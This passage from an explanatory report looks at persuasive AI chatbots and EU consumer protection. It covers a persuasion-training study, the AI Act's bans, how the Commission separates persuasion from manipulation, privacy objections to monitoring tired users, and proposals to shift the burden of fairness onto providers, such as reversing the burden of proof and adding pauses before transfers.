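The second round of training made the model's texts more persuasive than they were after the first (d = 0.30). About 58% of the time, a randomly chosen reader of the later texts would change their attitude more than a randomly chosen reader of the earlier ones. A third round, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). The effect of training depended on what people had thought beforehand. The experiment used short political texts, so it does not show how well such a model would sell a fund in conversation.

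The AI Act's bans still apply to anyone who uses such a model commercially in the EU, even if the model is free and open. But an anonymous fraudster is unlikely to obey them or display a disclosure. Against such people, users have to rely on their own judgment or on outside protection, such as a bank that delays suspicious transfers.

### The case for relying on users

Protecting people from all influence would also interfere with their choices. People are entitled to hear arguments and be persuaded by them, and a chatbot that refused to make any one-sided case would be of little use to someone who wanted the best argument for a policy. Adults may also choose to make a decision quickly, or while tired, and accept the consequences.

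It is also hard to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves. It says manipulation usually relies on hidden techniques and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Much influence falls in between. Advertising, for example, appeals to emotion and mainly serves the seller, but the AI Act treats it as legitimate in itself. The Commission also accepts subliminal techniques in a language course if the learner knows about them and agrees.

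Inattention makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. In the Commission's view, persuasion includes helping people evaluate what they are told. An honest, detailed message could do that for an alert reader but overwhelm a tired one. If whether a message was manipulative depended on the reader's state, a company could not tell in advance whether the message was lawful.

Technology companies also object on privacy grounds. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), a trade association's account of a meeting it organised in Brussels, warns against defining vulnerability by people's changing circumstances. Businesses would have to collect or infer more about people, possibly including details of their health, to find out who was vulnerable at a given moment. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) also warns that new rules on vulnerability would harm privacy,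 and calls them redundant.

A company whose chatbot monitors users for signs of exhaustion in order to protect them could use the same data to sell to them, which is a serious objection to such monitoring.

### The case for shifting the burden to providers

The privacy objection is much weaker against safeguards that apply to everyone. A chatbot that always lists a fund's charges does not need to detect which users are tired. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this approach in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which proposes redefining the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online, and making fairness by design and by default part of a business's professional duties. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) recommends that the law state explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches those duties.

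Providers are also better placed to find and fix problems. They can compare thousands of conversations, test different versions of a reply and change the product for everyone at once. A user sees one conversation and may never learn what it left out. Domínguez de Olazábal objects in particular to making people defend themselves against practices that companies deliberately design, test and profit from. This argument is strongest for deliberate manipulation and weaker for honest mistakes, which a provider may be unable to predict but can usually do more about than a tired user can.

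The campaign group EDRi (2026) wants traders to have to prove that their services are fair, instead of leaving regulators or consumers to prove that they are unfair. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Digital Regulation* that consumers struggle to prove unfair practices because they often cannot see how an algorithm works or uses their data. The firm also discusses a narrower proposal to reverse the burden of proof only where proving a case would be disproportionately difficult.

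Such a change could affect how companies treat inattentive users. A provider that had to demonstrate fairness would need evidence from people's normal use of its chatbot, including late at night and in the middle of other tasks, as well as any tests on attentive volunteers. But the cost could burden small companies most, and cautious providers might stop their chatbots from discussing investments at all. Some people would then get worse advice than an imperfect chatbot would have given them.

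Providers and users could share responsibility, with providers responsible for errors they can foresee, such as a missing fee, and users for the choice between funds. The law can also make decisions easier to reverse. In the Compass Banca case, the Italian authority wanted the lender to leave several days between selling a loan and selling unrelated insurance. The Court of Justice accepted that an authority may order such a pause once it has found a practice unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would be equally effective.

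A pause lets people reconsider when they are rested, so it can help even if they were not alert when they first agreed. EU consumers can already cancel many online purchases within 14 days. This right does not cover investments whose price moves with the market, because buyers could wait to see whether the price fell before deciding whether to cancel. A delay before the transfer would avoid that problem for someone moving savings into a fund.
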